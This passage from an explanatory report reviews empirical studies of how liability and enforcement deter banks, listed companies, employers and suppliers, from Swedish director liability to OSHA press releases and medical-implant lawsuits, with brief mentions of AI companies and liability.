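Researchers who studied private financial firms after this reform found that new directors were older when appointed, had less experience and sat on fewer other boards than those they replaced. Directors' pay also rose, presumably to compensate for the risk of liability. Unlike the American survey of bank directors, the Swedish evidence shows who actually joined the boards.

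The Swedish firms nevertheless seemed to take less risk. Their earnings became steadier and they moved further from default, meaning a more unusual loss would have been needed to ruin them. Steadier earnings normally increase this distance, so the two findings may largely reflect the same change. Sweden also began to require an extra capital buffer from its banks in September 2015, which could have made them safer for a different reason.

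The new boards may not have been worse at their job. Directors with fewer other board seats have more time for the bank, and an inexperienced director who is afraid of a fine may ask more questions than a confident expert. Risk fell in America as boards became more expert and in Sweden as they became less so, which suggests that expertise alone doesn't determine how much risk a bank takes. But an inexperienced board may also avoid risks worth taking or miss complicated ones, and earnings could stay steady for years before either problem became apparent.

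### Closing before the losses come

Some bankers respond to liability by leaving the business. Suppose a struggling bank has $1 million in assets and owes its depositors $900,000. If it closes today, its owners keep $100,000. If it stays open, its assets are equally likely to grow to $1.2 million or shrink to $700,000. Under double liability, the owners could have to pay in up to $80,000, the face value of their shares. The table shows what the owners can expect if the bank stays open (the numbers are again invented).

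| Liability rule | Owners' result if assets grow | Owners' result if assets shrink | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | $300,000 | $0 | $150,000 |
| Double | $300,000 | −$80,000 | $110,000 |
| Unlimited | $300,000 | −$200,000 | $50,000 |

On average, the bank's assets would fall to $950,000, so staying open would lose money overall. Owners with limited or double liability would stay open anyway, because depositors would bear some or all of the shortfall. Only owners with unlimited liability would do better by closing.

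*Choosing To Fail* (Anderson, Calomiris and Rhee, 2026) finds this kind of behavior in California during and after the Panic of 1893, when shareholders had unlimited liability at state banks and double liability at national banks. The researchers linked state bank presidents to census records to estimate what each man stood to lose. Ordinary measures of a bank's health predicted which state banks were forced into liquidation, but not which closed voluntarily. Voluntary closures depended on the president's exposure to liability, his wealth and the riskiness of the local economy. At national banks, personal exposure mattered less, and the banks that closed voluntarily looked more like those forced to close.

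This comparison is less reliable than one based on a change in the law, because bankers could choose between a state and a national charter and how many shares to own. Cautious bankers may have chosen differently from bold ones. The pattern still fits the idea that owners who could lose everything close a weak bank while it can still repay its depositors.

Those closures protected depositors but did some harm to borrowers. The paper concludes that heavy personal liability made credit shrink more in downturns, when local businesses had the most trouble finding another lender. In ordinary times, closing a bank early may do little damage because healthier banks can take over its customers. But when many liable owners become afraid and close their banks at the same time, the closures can worsen the slump even if each is prudent for the bank concerned.

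## How banks and listed companies behave after a peer is punished

The most direct evidence on general deterrence, the effect of punishing one firm on how others behave, comes from studies that follow firms in the same industry or place as a punished firm. Studies of changes in liability law instead show how managers behave when they themselves have more to lose. The banking studies look at sanctions by regulators, while the studies of listed companies also cover class actions, in which a few shareholders sue on behalf of everyone who lost money in the same way.

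### Banks that resemble a sanctioned bank

*The spillover effect of enforcement actions on bank risk-taking* (Caiazza, Cotugno and colleagues, 2018) examined sanctions for faults in lending. Unsanctioned banks reacted much as the sanctioned banks did, getting rid of problem loans and lending less. Banks that more closely resembled a sanctioned bank reacted more strongly.

Deterrence would lead banks to cut lending after a similar bank is sanctioned, because they can expect inspectors to object to the same kind of loan. But similar banks also face the same economic conditions. If property developers in one region stop repaying, all their lenders will want fewer such loans, and supervisors will probably sanction the lender with the most. The others would then cut back even if they never heard about the sanction. A cut in lending also doesn't necessarily show that a bank is taking more care,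 since a frightened bank may turn away sound borrowers as well as bad ones.

Banks may also become more careful after a rival is punished because they face less competition. A regulator's order can tightly restrict what a troubled bank may do. *Essays on Banking*, a University of Colorado thesis, presents evidence that competition in the local market declines after such orders and that rival banks then become more stable. A bank with weaker competitors may have less need to lend to risky borrowers, so it would look more careful even if the punishment had not frightened its managers.

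### Neighbouring banks with different regulators

*Regulatory Supervision through Deterrence* (Gopalan, Hann and Mazur, 2020) avoids both problems. Three federal agencies supervise American banks. In 2019 the FDIC supervised 3,459, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) 1,115 and the Federal Reserve 788. Two banks in the same town can therefore lend to the same people but have different supervisors. The agencies first try to resolve problems in private. If that fails, they take formal action, usually at the end of an examination, and since 1989 they have had to make that action public.

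Suppose the FDIC publishes an order against a bank for careless lending. Nearby banks could draw at least three conclusions from it, each implying a different pattern of behavior.

| What nearby banks conclude | Other banks under the FDIC | Banks under the OCC or the Federal Reserve | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local borrowers are in trouble | Take more care | Take more care | None |
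| The FDIC is more likely to act than they thought | Take more care | Carry on | FDIC banks improve more |
| The FDIC is short of staff, or tolerates a lot before it acts | Carry on | Carry on | None |

Only the second conclusion would lead to a difference between the two groups. As in other difference-in-differences studies, subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the effect of local trouble that hits both equally. Here it also removes the effect of weaker competition, because a neighbouring bank can win the punished bank's customers no matter who regulates the neighbour.

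Gopalan and colleagues compared the two groups over the 12 quarters after each action, adjusting for the banks' loans, profits, bad debts and funding. Banks with the same regulator as the punished bank improved relative to the others. The gap was larger without the actions of 2008 to 2013, perhaps because banks find it easier to raise capital outside a crisis. It also varied with the sizes of the punished bank and the observing bank, relative to other banks under the same regulator in the same state. The researchers had recognised that an order against a large bank might show that the agency was serious, or might suggest that it was already fully occupied.

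One other explanation has not been ruled out. If the FDIC tightened all its examinations in a state, it would issue more orders there and also press its other banks harder in private. Those banks would then improve because of their own examiners rather than general deterrence, whether or not they had read about the order against their neighbour.

The measured gap is probably too small, because most of the comparison banks must also have seen their own regulator punish someone during the 12 quarters. The three agencies together took 341 enforcement actions a year between 2017 and 2019, according to Banking Dive, or about 20 per state over three years.

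Between 2023 and 2025 the Federal Reserve averaged 42 actions a year, down from 81, while the OCC's average rose from 91 to 95. This difference could be used to test whether banks respond to the threat from their own regulator. If they do, banks under the Federal Reserve should have increased their risk-taking relative to nearby banks under the OCC. Silicon Valley Bank, which the Federal Reserve supervised, is one example, but one bank is not enough evidence.

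### Company accounts after a peer's punishment

Researchers can't use a capital ratio to judge how careful a software company is, so they often look at its accounts. Companies record some income and costs before or after the money moves, and the resulting differences between reported profit and cash received are called accruals. For example, a company that delivers goods in December and gets paid in March has an accrual at the end of the year. Many accruals follow automatically from the business, but others depend on managers' judgment, such as estimates of how many customers will never pay. Researchers predict a company's normal accruals from figures such as its sales growth, and call the remainder discretionary accruals. A large positive remainder may mean that managers have inflated the profit, though an unusual year can also produce one.

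Jennings, Kedia and Rajgopal, in *The Deterrence Effects of SEC Enforcement and Class Action Litigation*, measured discretionary accruals at companies whose industry peers had faced an SEC action, a class action or both. The main sample had 474 SEC actions and 1,111 class actions from 1996 to 2006, according to McCord's *Frequently Maligned Class Action Lawsuits Actually Deter Financial Wrongdoing* (2011). The companies cut their discretionary accruals by an amount equal to 14% to 22% of the average return on assets (profit as a share of assets). For a company with $1 billion in assets and a 4% return, that would remove $5.6 million to $8.8 million from a reported profit of $40 million. The result held for different definitions of an industry and for a longer period, 1976 to 2006.

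Isolated cases had no effect on peers. Jennings and colleagues conclude that changing peers' behavior probably takes sustained and repeated enforcement. This fits the earlier model, in which a rival keeps a tally of past cases, particularly because enforcement was rare. Only 0.74% of the firms in the sample faced SEC enforcement, and 1.28% faced a class action.

But accruals also reverse without enforcement. A company that records March's sales in December has fewer sales left to record in March, so aggressive accounting lowers later profits. Choi, Karpoff and colleagues (2023), in *Enforcement Waves and Spillovers*, studied 1,286 American enforcement actions for false accounts between 1978 and 2015. A quarter of them fell into 27 waves, each within one industry, and reporting violations in the industry had usually clustered beforehand. Repeated enforcement is therefore likely to come when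 an industry's accounts are unusually inflated and its accruals are about to reverse, which may not be true of a lone case. The contrast between repeated and isolated cases could come from deterrence, reversal or both. To separate the two, a study would need to include industries with equally inflated accounts and no enforcement.

An enforcer can also bring many cases at once. The SEC has done this under what it called a "broken windows" approach, announcing cases against groups of unconnected firms for similar minor violations in a single press release. *Broken Windows Securities Enforcement*, a dissertation, offers evidence that these sweeps gave companies a reason to improve their internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud. The sweeps also used up staff time, which affected the other investigations the SEC could pursue.

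### Copying misconduct that goes unpunished

Companies may be more likely to misbehave after they see a peer's misconduct go unpunished. Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015), in *Evidence on Contagion in Earnings Management*, collected 2,376 restatements from 1997 to 2008 in which a company admitted overstating its earlier profits. After a restatement, other companies in the same industry or metropolitan area were more likely to begin inflating their own profits.

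Companies in one industry often face the same pressures, so they might have started misreporting at about the same time without copying each other. The researchers used timing to separate the two explanations. On average, 2.6 years passed between the start of a company's false reporting and its public admission. Peers that began misreporting during that interval could not have been copying public news, so the researchers used those cases to measure the effect of shared pressures. They attributed to copying only the extra cases that began after the admission. Peers also tended to misstate the same kind of item, such as revenue, as the company that had admitted misreporting, which shared pressures explain less easily.

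The copying did not appear when the restating company had faced SEC enforcement or a class action. Kedia and colleagues take this as evidence of deterrence. It suggests that enforcement can deter by keeping conduct in an industry from getting worse, so a before-and-after study that found no change in peers' conduct could miss a real effect.

The severity of the misconduct makes this finding harder to interpret. Peers also did not copy the most severe restatements, perhaps because such large manipulation looked too dangerous to imitate. *The road not taken* showed that the SEC tends to act on larger misstatements, so peers might have avoided copying the punished companies because of the size of the misstatements, not the punishment. Restatements that drew SEC enforcement are also a minority, so a real tendency to copy them would be harder to detect.

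The copying stopped between 2003 and 2005, soon after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and some of it returned between 2006 and 2008. The researchers suggest that the new law's deterrent effect had worn off. If so, a burst of enforcement may deter for only a few years, and a study ending in 2005 would have missed the resurgence.

### Peers that say less

Donelson, Flam and Yust (2019) studied only private suits in *Spillover Effects in Securities Litigation*. In the years after shareholders sued a company, the quality of financial reporting improved at other companies in its industry, whether the suit settled or a court dismissed it.

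Voluntary disclosures, such as managers' forecasts of their own profits, showed a different pattern. After a peer was sued, companies on average issued more profit warnings but published their forecasts later. The response also varied with a company's F-Score, which uses its accounts to estimate how likely it is to be misreporting. Companies with a higher estimated risk generally became less forthcoming, and their forecasts became more optimistic. These companies had the most reason to fear a suit, and investors most needed information from them.

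Companies that voluntarily disclosed less seem to have benefited somewhat, as they faced fewer of the suits that courts later dismissed. Better financial reporting was also associated with fewer dismissed suits but, puzzlingly, with more settled ones. Donelson and colleagues wonder whether a company that adjusts too much after a peer is punished attracts plaintiffs' lawyers.

The published study differs on several of these points. In *Spillover Effects in Disclosure-Related Securities Litigation* (2022), the same researchers narrowed the sample to suits about what companies had disclosed. They report that peers gave more forecasts of profits and sales, responded mainly to suits that later settled, and faced fewer suits themselves afterwards. The abstract does not mention weaker reporters holding back, so that finding is best treated as provisional. It is still the closest this literature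 comes to testing whether suits make the riskiest peers more secretive.

In the published study, the changes in forecasts were concentrated in industries with few lawsuits, where a suit is more noteworthy. This may not contradict the finding that isolated enforcement does not change peers' accounts, because issuing a forecast is easy, while cutting accruals means reporting a lower profit. One suit could therefore be enough to change forecasts but not accruals.

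A later study with a clearer comparison group, *The Effect of Shareholder Scrutiny on Corporate Tax Behavior* (Donelson, Glenn and colleagues, 2024), followed companies whose shareholders had sued over tax avoidance. After the suits, both the sued companies and their industry peers reduced their tax avoidance relative to control firms, and the peers that had been avoiding the most tax changed the most. This fits deterrence, because those peers were the most exposed to a similar suit. But their tax avoidance was also the most extreme, so some of them would have moved back toward normal anyway.

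### State-owned companies in China

"Punish One, Teach a Hundred", a study of Chinese listed companies, does more than most studies to rule out other explanations. A listed company in China can guarantee a bank loan to a private firm in which its controlling owners also have a stake. If the private firm defaults, the listed company pays, and its small shareholders lose money for the benefit of the controlling owners. Regulators have punished companies for such guarantees when they were fraudulent.

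D'Acunto, Weber and Xie compared state-owned and private listed companies in the same prefecture, a local administrative area, in the same year, so both kinds faced the same local economy. Heads of state-owned companies could expect their political connections to protect them, so a local punishment should have surprised them more. In the 2019 version of *Punish One, Teach a Hundred*, state-owned companies cut their guarantees by 2.4 percentage points of assets relative to the comparison firms, while private companies barely reacted. The effect disappeared when the researchers assigned the punishments to random dates.

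Differences among the state-owned companies support the same conclusion. Younger chief executives, who had longer careers to lose before compulsory retirement at 60, reacted more than older ones. Executives who had worked abroad, and might find a job there again, reacted less.

The researchers also checked whether companies had merely hidden their guarantees. The private firms that used to benefit from them borrowed less from banks and invested less, which they would have had no reason to do if the guarantees had continued in secret. Few other studies of peers check their results against what happened to someone other than the suspected company. The state-owned companies' investment also fell, by 1.1 percentage points, but their productivity rose, so they were probably cutting waste.

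Two features of the result limit how far it applies elsewhere. First, local officials may have told state-owned companies to clean up after a punishment nearby. The researchers regard such pressure as part of how punishment works, but no official can instruct a private company in the same way. Second, companies that shared the punished firm's industry, but not necessarily its location, did not react, although the regulator publishes its decisions. Reactions were about twice as large after more prominent punishments, such as those that made up more of the news about the punished firm. Executives seem to have responded more to how noticeable a punishment was than to a calculation of their own risk. The published version describes the effect as going beyond the information that a punishment conveys.

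### What share prices can show

Many studies measure how peers' share prices, rather than their conduct, change around the news of an enforcement action. In these event studies, a price change in a short window is good evidence that the news caused it, because few other things are likely to move a whole industry on the same day.

Choi and colleagues measured the change on the day the market first learned of a company's misconduct, and Donelson and colleagues measured it over the three days around the filing of a suit. Agarwal and Muckley (2022), in *Law enforcement spillover effects in the financial sector*, studied sanctions on British financial firms between 2009 and 2019. British regulators usually announce a case only once they have established misconduct, so all the news comes out in a single announcement. The researchers started with 171 sanctions and excluded those on individuals,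 those that had already leaked, and those that coincided with other news about the firm, which left 69.

| News | Period measured | Average change in peers' share prices |
|---|---|---|
| American accounting misconduct that led to enforcement, all cases | 1 day | −0.08% |
| The same, first case in an industry wave | 1 day | −0.30% |
| American shareholder suit, later dismissed | 3 days | −0.08% |
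| American shareholder suit, later settled | 3 days | −0.25% |
| British sanction on a financial firm | 3 days | −0.48% |

Across all the shareholder suits, peers' share prices fell by an average of 0.17%, or $17 million for a company worth $10 billion. A fall that small can be detected only by averaging across many companies. Shares in peers with weaker financial reporting fell further, by 2.7% over 60 trading days against 1.1% for those with stronger reporting, so investors seem to have a fair idea of which peers are exposed.

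A fall in a company's share price after a rival is sued shows that investors expect trouble, but not that the company has changed its behavior. Suppose investors think a suit would cost the company $1 billion, and news of the rival's suit raises the company's chance of being sued from 2% to 4%. They will value the company at $20 million less, even if its managers ignore the news. If investors expected the managers to bring the chance back to 2% with cheap precautions, the price would hardly move. A large fall could therefore mean that investors expect little deterrence.

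Kedia and colleagues give two more reasons for caution. Peers' share prices may fall because investors now suspect those companies' past accounts, which is not evidence of what the companies will do next. Or the scandal may reveal that the whole industry was less profitable than people believed, and that honest peers had expanded too much because they relied on the cheating company's figures.

Enforcement can raise peers' share prices. *The Valuation Impact of SEC Enforcement Actions on Nontarget Foreign Firms* (Silvers, 2016) looked at foreign companies listed in the United States around the dates when the SEC acted against other foreign companies. The first group's shares rose, and rose more for companies from countries with weak legal protection. This suggests that investors expected American enforcement to deter managers from taking shareholders' money for themselves. The gains shrank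 over time as the market got used to the SEC's new policy.

British investors did not react when regulators punished only an individual. That may be sensible, since shareholders don't pay the individual's fine. But it is weak evidence about managers, who might be more alarmed by the punishment of someone like themselves than by a penalty on a company.

Share prices react less to new cases as an enforcement wave goes on. The first company in a wave lost 19.3% of its value on the day the news broke, and its peers lost 0.30%. By the end of the wave, a newly accused company lost 13.2% and its peers almost nothing. The later companies lost less that day because their shares had already been falling as one peer after another got into trouble, not because they had behaved better. Over the full year before enforcers targeted them, early and late companies lost about the same, close to 32%.

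Expectations thus move most with the first case, while peers' accounts change only after several. These findings are compatible, as the earlier example of the AI lab shows. The first successful suit raised the rival lab's estimate of its chance of paying by more than any later suit did, but the lab did not buy the safeguard until the fifth. A study of share prices around the fifth suit would find almost no reaction, even though that suit had the largest effect on the lab's conduct.

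### Punished banks that took more risk

One recent study seems to contradict all this. Thornton, Altunbaş and Uymaz examined nearly 1,000 listed American banks from 1998 to 2023 and found that those facing enforcement actions or class actions took more risk. The link was much stronger for banks that had faced several. Bangor University's *Stricter oversight needed as financial misconduct drives risk-taking in banking* quotes Uymaz as concluding that there "appears to be no deterrent effect".

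The study covers banks that the authorities punished, so it bears on specific deterrence. A bank might stay reckless after its third penalty while its rivals became careful. If general deterrence worked and unpunished banks reduced their risks after watching a case, a punished bank that stayed the same would look riskier by comparison.

The link may also run from risk to punishment. In a separate analysis of 302 sanctions on Italian banks between 2005 and 2012, Caiazza and colleagues found that the authorities sanctioned banks that already had high credit risk and poor profits. Those banks did not become more stable in the first year after the sanction and took at least two years to improve. So even if every penalty worked, risky banks would collect more penalties and still be risky soon afterwards. Punishment could well make banks riskier, for instance if fines use up money and management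 time needed for careful lending, but a correlation cannot establish that.

Other evidence on punished banks is more encouraging. *Formal Enforcement Actions and Bank Behavior*, which studied American banks from 2000 to 2010, found that formal enforcement actions over a bank's safety reduced its share of bad loans and its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones. The banks did not raise their capital, and the effects were weaker after the financial crisis.

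### Lawsuits compared with regulators' actions

Only the research on listed companies allows a comparison between private suits and public enforcement. Jennings and colleagues found that peers reacted most strongly when a company faced both, according to McCord. When it faced only one, class actions usually had more effect than SEC enforcement. McCord, who ran a blog promoting investor protection, had an interest in this result, but the paper offers plausible reasons for it. Class actions were more common than SEC cases and recovered at least twice as much money.

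SEC actions also had more effect on peers in competitive industries, while class actions had more effect in industries with many companies. A well-known defendant made a difference only if it faced both an SEC action and a class action, which is evidence against the idea that an enforcer can deter an industry just by targeting a famous company.

The SEC and private lawyers choose different cases, so differences in how peers respond may reflect the underlying misconduct and don't establish that class actions are the stronger deterrent. When a company faced both, the class action preceded the SEC's action by an average of 297 days. Peers may have taken the lawsuit as a sign that the SEC would follow, so some of their response to the SEC's action may have come before it.

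The evidence on lawsuits is also weaker at showing cause and effect. The two studies that best separate the effect of a peer's punishment from local events, the comparison of neighbouring banks and the Chinese study, both concern regulators. Research on private suits mostly compares companies by industry, and whatever tempted one company to cheat probably affected others in its industry. The tax study, which uses control firms, is the most persuasive evidence that a lawsuit changes the conduct of companies that nobody sued. But the companies that shareholders sued had been avoiding unusually large amounts of tax, and their peers may have had other reasons to stop.

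## Random audits, publicised penalties and product lawsuits outside finance

In studies of banks and listed companies, it is hard to separate the effect of a punishment from the effect of whatever led the enforcer to the punished firm. Choosing firms by lottery solves this problem, because it makes the neighbours of punished firms similar, on average, to those of firms the enforcer left alone. Any later difference between the two groups of neighbours must come from enforcement or luck, and statisticians can estimate how much luck is likely to contribute.

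### Tax visits assigned by lottery

American employers regularly deposit payroll taxes and the income tax they withhold from wages. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, uses an algorithm to flag firms that seem to be falling behind. For *Heard it through the Grapevine*, Boning, Guyton and colleagues worked with the IRS to randomly divide 12,172 flagged firms, whose risk was a little too low for a routine visit, into three groups. In early 2015 the IRS sent officers to 4,209 firms, sent 4,069 a letter about their deposits, and left the other 3,894 alone.

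Over the following year the visited firms paid an average of $10,233 more than the firms left alone. Firms that were sent letters paid $322 more, too little to distinguish from zero. After three months 78% of the visited firms had dropped off the IRS's list of risky firms, but so had 67% of the firms left alone. Most of the apparent success was therefore regression to the mean, which a before-and-after comparison would have wrongly credited to the visits.

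The researchers then looked at firms outside the experiment that shared a tax preparer, a postal area or an owner with a firm inside it. These links aren't random, because a preparer with one flagged client may attract others who pay late. So the researchers compared only firms with the same number of links to the experiment. Suppose two bakeries each use a preparer with one flagged client. If the lottery sends an officer to only one of those clients, only one bakery is linked to a visited firm, and which one is random.

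The other clients of a visited firm's preparer did pay more, but the increase took time to appear. Each client paid an extra $86 in the first quarter after the visit, $52 in the second, $156 in the third and $243 in the fourth, and only the last figure was clearly different from zero. Boning and colleagues suggest that preparers passed on the news when they next spoke to each client, which may not be often. Since a firm in the experiment shared its preparer with 23 others on average, the yearly total came to $12,258 per visit, or 1.2 times what the visited firm itself paid.

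The ratio of 1.2 is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval around the $12,258 estimate runs from about $1,100 to $23,400. The researchers tested six kinds of link for both visits and letters, and this was the only one of the 12 yearly totals to pass the usual 5% significance test. If none of the links mattered and the tests were independent, at least one would still pass about 46% of the time. Preparers are a likely channel, because their job involves talking to firms about tax, but the result needs to be replicated.

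Visits had no clear effect on the total tax paid by firms in the same postal area, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large one. The confidence interval for a whole ZIP code runs from a loss of about $355,000 per visit to a gain of about $247,000. A firm in the experiment shared its ZIP code with 659 other employers on average, so a small change in what each paid could go undetected and still add up to more than the direct effect on the visited firm.

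Even random assignment can't detect deterrence that affects everyone equally, just as comparing rivals can't detect it if they all respond equally to a lawsuit. Boning and colleagues say they did not estimate this wider effect.

### Letters about audits

*Firm Networks and Tax Compliance* (Almunia, Henning and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer experiment in Uganda, where the tax authority can compare what a seller and a buyer each report about the same sale. The researchers chose trading pairs at random and sent letters about mismatches to the seller, the buyer or both. The pairs that received letters corrected 23.8% of the mismatches, 14 times the rate among other pairs. Sellers made most of the corrections, even when only the buyer received a letter.

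Those sellers changed their reports although the authority had not written to them, which shows that firms pass on news of enforcement. But the letter concerned the seller's own sale, so the seller had good reason to expect to be next. A rival that reads about someone else's lawsuit has to judge whether its own conduct is similar enough to put it at risk of a suit.

*Tax Audits as Scarecrows* reports another experiment, which tested whether firms weigh the risk of punishment as Becker's model assumes. Researchers wrote to 20,440 firms in Uruguay with true information about matters such as the chance of an audit and the size of the penalties. Firms that learned about audits paid more tax, but their response did not match a calculation of expected penalties. The paper argues that the letters frightened managers, who then largely ignored the actual probability.

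If managers react to lawsuits in the same way, the earlier model, in which a rival keeps a tally of cases, is too orderly. One alarming suit could change conduct at once, and later suits might add little. But the Uruguayan firms received letters addressed to them, which are more alarming than news about a competitor. A company whose lawyers and finance staff must approve large expenses may also weigh the risks more carefully than a manager deciding alone.

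### Press releases above a fixed penalty

Regulators seldom choose enforcement targets at random, but some of their rules come close to doing so. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety rules in 29 American states. In May 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000 in most regions, or $45,000 in the rest. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this rule to measure how publicity about one workplace affects others.

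Suppose inspectors fine one factory $39,000 and another $41,000. The factories probably have similar safety problems, and a slightly stricter inspector could have reversed the order, but the rule calls for a press release only about the second. If workplaces near the second factory then improve more than workplaces near the first, the press release is the likely reason. Larger fines may also have an effect of their own, so Johnson fitted one line to the cases below the threshold and another to the cases above it, then measured the gap between the lines at the threshold. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

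The method fails if someone can choose which side of the threshold a case falls on. OSHA had not announced the threshold to the public, so employers had no obvious reason to bargain for a penalty just below it. Inspectors knew more about it, but penalties did not bunch on either side of the threshold, and workplaces on the two sides had similar records. In the 2017 draft of the paper, Johnson also looked for jumps at other penalty sizes, where no rule applied, and found none.

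The regional offices followed the rule loosely. According to Johnson's *Online Appendix*, crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. When the original penalty was above the threshold, inspectors who later visited workplaces in the same industry within 5 km found 0.40 fewer violations. If crossing the threshold affected these workplaces only through the press release, the effect of an actual release was about four times as large, or 1.68 fewer violations, because only about a quarter of the cases owed their release to the threshold.

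| Distance from the publicised workplace | Fall in violations per inspection | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 km | 1.68 | 73% |
| Up to 10 km | 0.84 | 37% |
| Up to 25 km | 0.81 | 37% |
| Up to 50 km | 0.66 | 30% |

The 73% estimate has a wide margin of error, from roughly a fifth of all violations to all of them. Workplaces in other industries did not change, even those nearby. An improving local economy or a tougher local OSHA office would probably have affected them too, so the pattern fits general deterrence better than either explanation.

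Inspectors find violations only at the workplaces they visit, and many inspections follow an accident or a complaint. If press releases prevented accidents at the most dangerous workplaces, inspectors would visit those workplaces less, which would bias the results. Johnson therefore repeated the analysis using only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. Penalties at nearby workplaces fell by about 43% in the planned inspections and 45% in all inspections, although the 43% figure is less certain.

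The 2017 draft also counted inspections that followed a death or the hospitalisation of several workers, which are harder to hide than a missing guardrail. Areas near a penalty above the threshold had 0.13 fewer of these inspections over three years, against an average of just under 0.3. The direction is encouraging, but luck probably accounts for part of the difference, because its size is hard to believe. If crossing the threshold led to a press release in only a quarter of the areas, each release would have had to prevent about 0.5 of these inspections, more than the average area had.

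Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. In an earlier draft, Johnson counted only workplaces within 5 km and estimated at least 40, which he described as an underestimate. Either way, a press release is much cheaper than the inspections. But firms on both sides of the threshold for a press release paid nearly the same fine, so the study measures only what publicity adds to a fine and cannot show what publicity would do without one.

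Within 10 km, a press release cut violations by 1.77 per inspection in counties where unions were more common, but had no effect in other counties. Johnson concludes that employers improved safety because workers could use the news to demand it, so fear of OSHA may not have been the reason. Strongly unionised counties differ from others in many ways, so this comparison is weaker than the one at the threshold. Still, if Johnson is right, a penalty deters rivals only where someone can use it to put pressure on them.

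Johnson also argues that employers were not learning which rules OSHA cared about, because violations of the rules named in the press release and violations of other rules both fell by 0.22 per inspection. But the named rules had accounted for fewer violations to begin with, so their violations fell by 25%, compared with 15% for the rest. Some employers may well have used the press release to decide which rules to focus on.

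### What managers remember

A penalty can directly deter managers at other firms only if they hear about it. Thornton and colleagues tested whether such news reached managers in their survey of American firms. They picked eight severe penalties that the Environmental Protection Agency had announced in the second half of 2000. In one case, a Denver electroplating company had let metals into the city sewers despite 56 warnings over ten years. The company paid $250,000, and its vice-president was sentenced to 12 months in jail. The researchers telephoned the person responsible for environmental compliance at other facilities in the same industry and state as each case, and 80% agreed to take part.

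Only 42% recognised the case when the interviewer described it. Their job was to know the rules, and the case involved a serious penalty in their own line of business, so the executives who set their budgets may have known even less. But 89% could name some enforcement action against another firm, and 63% said their firm had done something about compliance after learning of one. Managers seem more likely to form a general impression of enforcement than to notice any particular case.

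The 63% comes from managers' own accounts, and the survey had no comparison group of firms that had heard of no penalties, so it can't show how many would have acted anyway. Firms whose managers recalled more cases were more likely to report having acted, but according to Johnson's draft, the researchers warned against reading this as cause and effect. For example, a manager already replacing pipes may start paying attention to what happened to companies with bad ones.

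### Medical implants and over-deterrence

In these studies, the firms that responded mostly did what the enforcer wanted, but lawsuits over medical implants had a different effect. Implant makers in the 1980s bought plastics and silicone from large chemical companies such as DuPont, which sold the materials to many industries. These suppliers warned them that testing the implants was not the supplier's job. Patients then began to have serious problems with jaw implants and silicone breast implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, and many of its patients sued DuPont, which could afford to pay damages.

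*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines how lawsuits over jaw and breast implants affected other implants, such as artificial joints and heart valves. According to the paper's 2019 version, the suits alarmed companies that supplied materials to any implant maker, and a growing number of them stopped selling to the industry. The researchers counted American patents for medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. Patents for implants and for other medical devices followed similar trends until 1990, after which implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others.

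Implant makers might have invented less because they feared being sued, or because patients wanted fewer implants. To check, Galasso and Luo compared American firms with foreign ones, which faced similar demand and legal worries but could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. Patenting by American firms fell significantly relative to patenting by foreign firms, so the shortage of materials probably caused the decline. The chemical companies' own research on polymers did not decline, presumably because implants were a small part of their sales.

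A supplier can lose very little by withdrawing when patients lose a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chemical company earns $200,000 a year from implant makers and faces a 1% yearly chance of suits costing $100 million. Its expected loss is $1 million a year, so it stops selling. If the implants were worth $50 million a year to patients, this is over-deterrence, because society has given up $50 million to avoid $1 million of harm. But if a test costing $100,000 a year could prevent 95% of the injuries, the company could run the test, keep selling and still expect to earn $50,000 a year. The same threat of suits would then produce the response that liability law is meant to produce.

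The suppliers had no such test, because they neither designed the implants nor knew how each one would behave in the body. Their only possible precaution was to leave. Their response fits Tsoy's model, in which liability for accidents a company cannot prevent mostly shrinks the business.

In 1998 Congress passed a law that exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implant. Patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later. Galasso and Luo present this only as an illustration, since other things also changed in those years. They put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more but did not subtract the injuries those devices might have caused, so the case for over-deterrence is strong but incomplete.

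Galasso and Luo cite earlier research, including their own, in which higher liability on average went with more research spending and more patents. Their later study of medical devices, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that after product suits, both the sued firms and others selling the same kind of device introduced fewer new products. Makers of other kinds of device did not cut back, and patenting did not slow. The study also found signs that the suits led firms to develop safer devices. The drop in new products could mean that firms were abandoning useful ideas or taking longer to make them safe.

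Galasso and Luo expect suppliers to withdraw where harms are hard to predict and their customers are small enough to go bankrupt. They say this could happen in artificial intelligence. OpenAI is in a better position than DuPont was, because it ran the tests that California complains about and can change them. A company that rents computers to hundreds of AI start-ups and cannot see what each is building would be closer to DuPont's position.

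### Frequent violations and rare disasters

Tax deposits and workplace hazards suit these experiments partly because there are so many of them. About 6.5 million American employers file payroll tax returns, and the extra $243 that Boning and colleagues found in the fourth quarter is about 1% of what the average employer deposits in a quarter. It took almost 1.8 million quarterly observations to detect it. A researcher studying five or six rivals of a sued company could not detect a change that small and would have to look for a much larger one.

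Compliance is also easier to define in these settings. An employer knows how much tax it has withheld, and an OSHA inspector can point to a missing guardrail. After a rare disaster, firms may disagree about what went wrong, and courts may need years to decide what reasonable care required. A manager may therefore be as frightened as an employer near a factory whose penalty was publicised, but not know what to fix.

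The threat of a lawsuit after a rare disaster is also weaker than the threat of an inspection. OSHA and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections in 2016, covering less than 1% of workplaces, but an employer who read about a neighbour's fine could still imagine an inspector arriving next month. Nobody can sue a company over an accident that has not happened, and a company that has never had a serious accident can reasonably expect not to have one this year.

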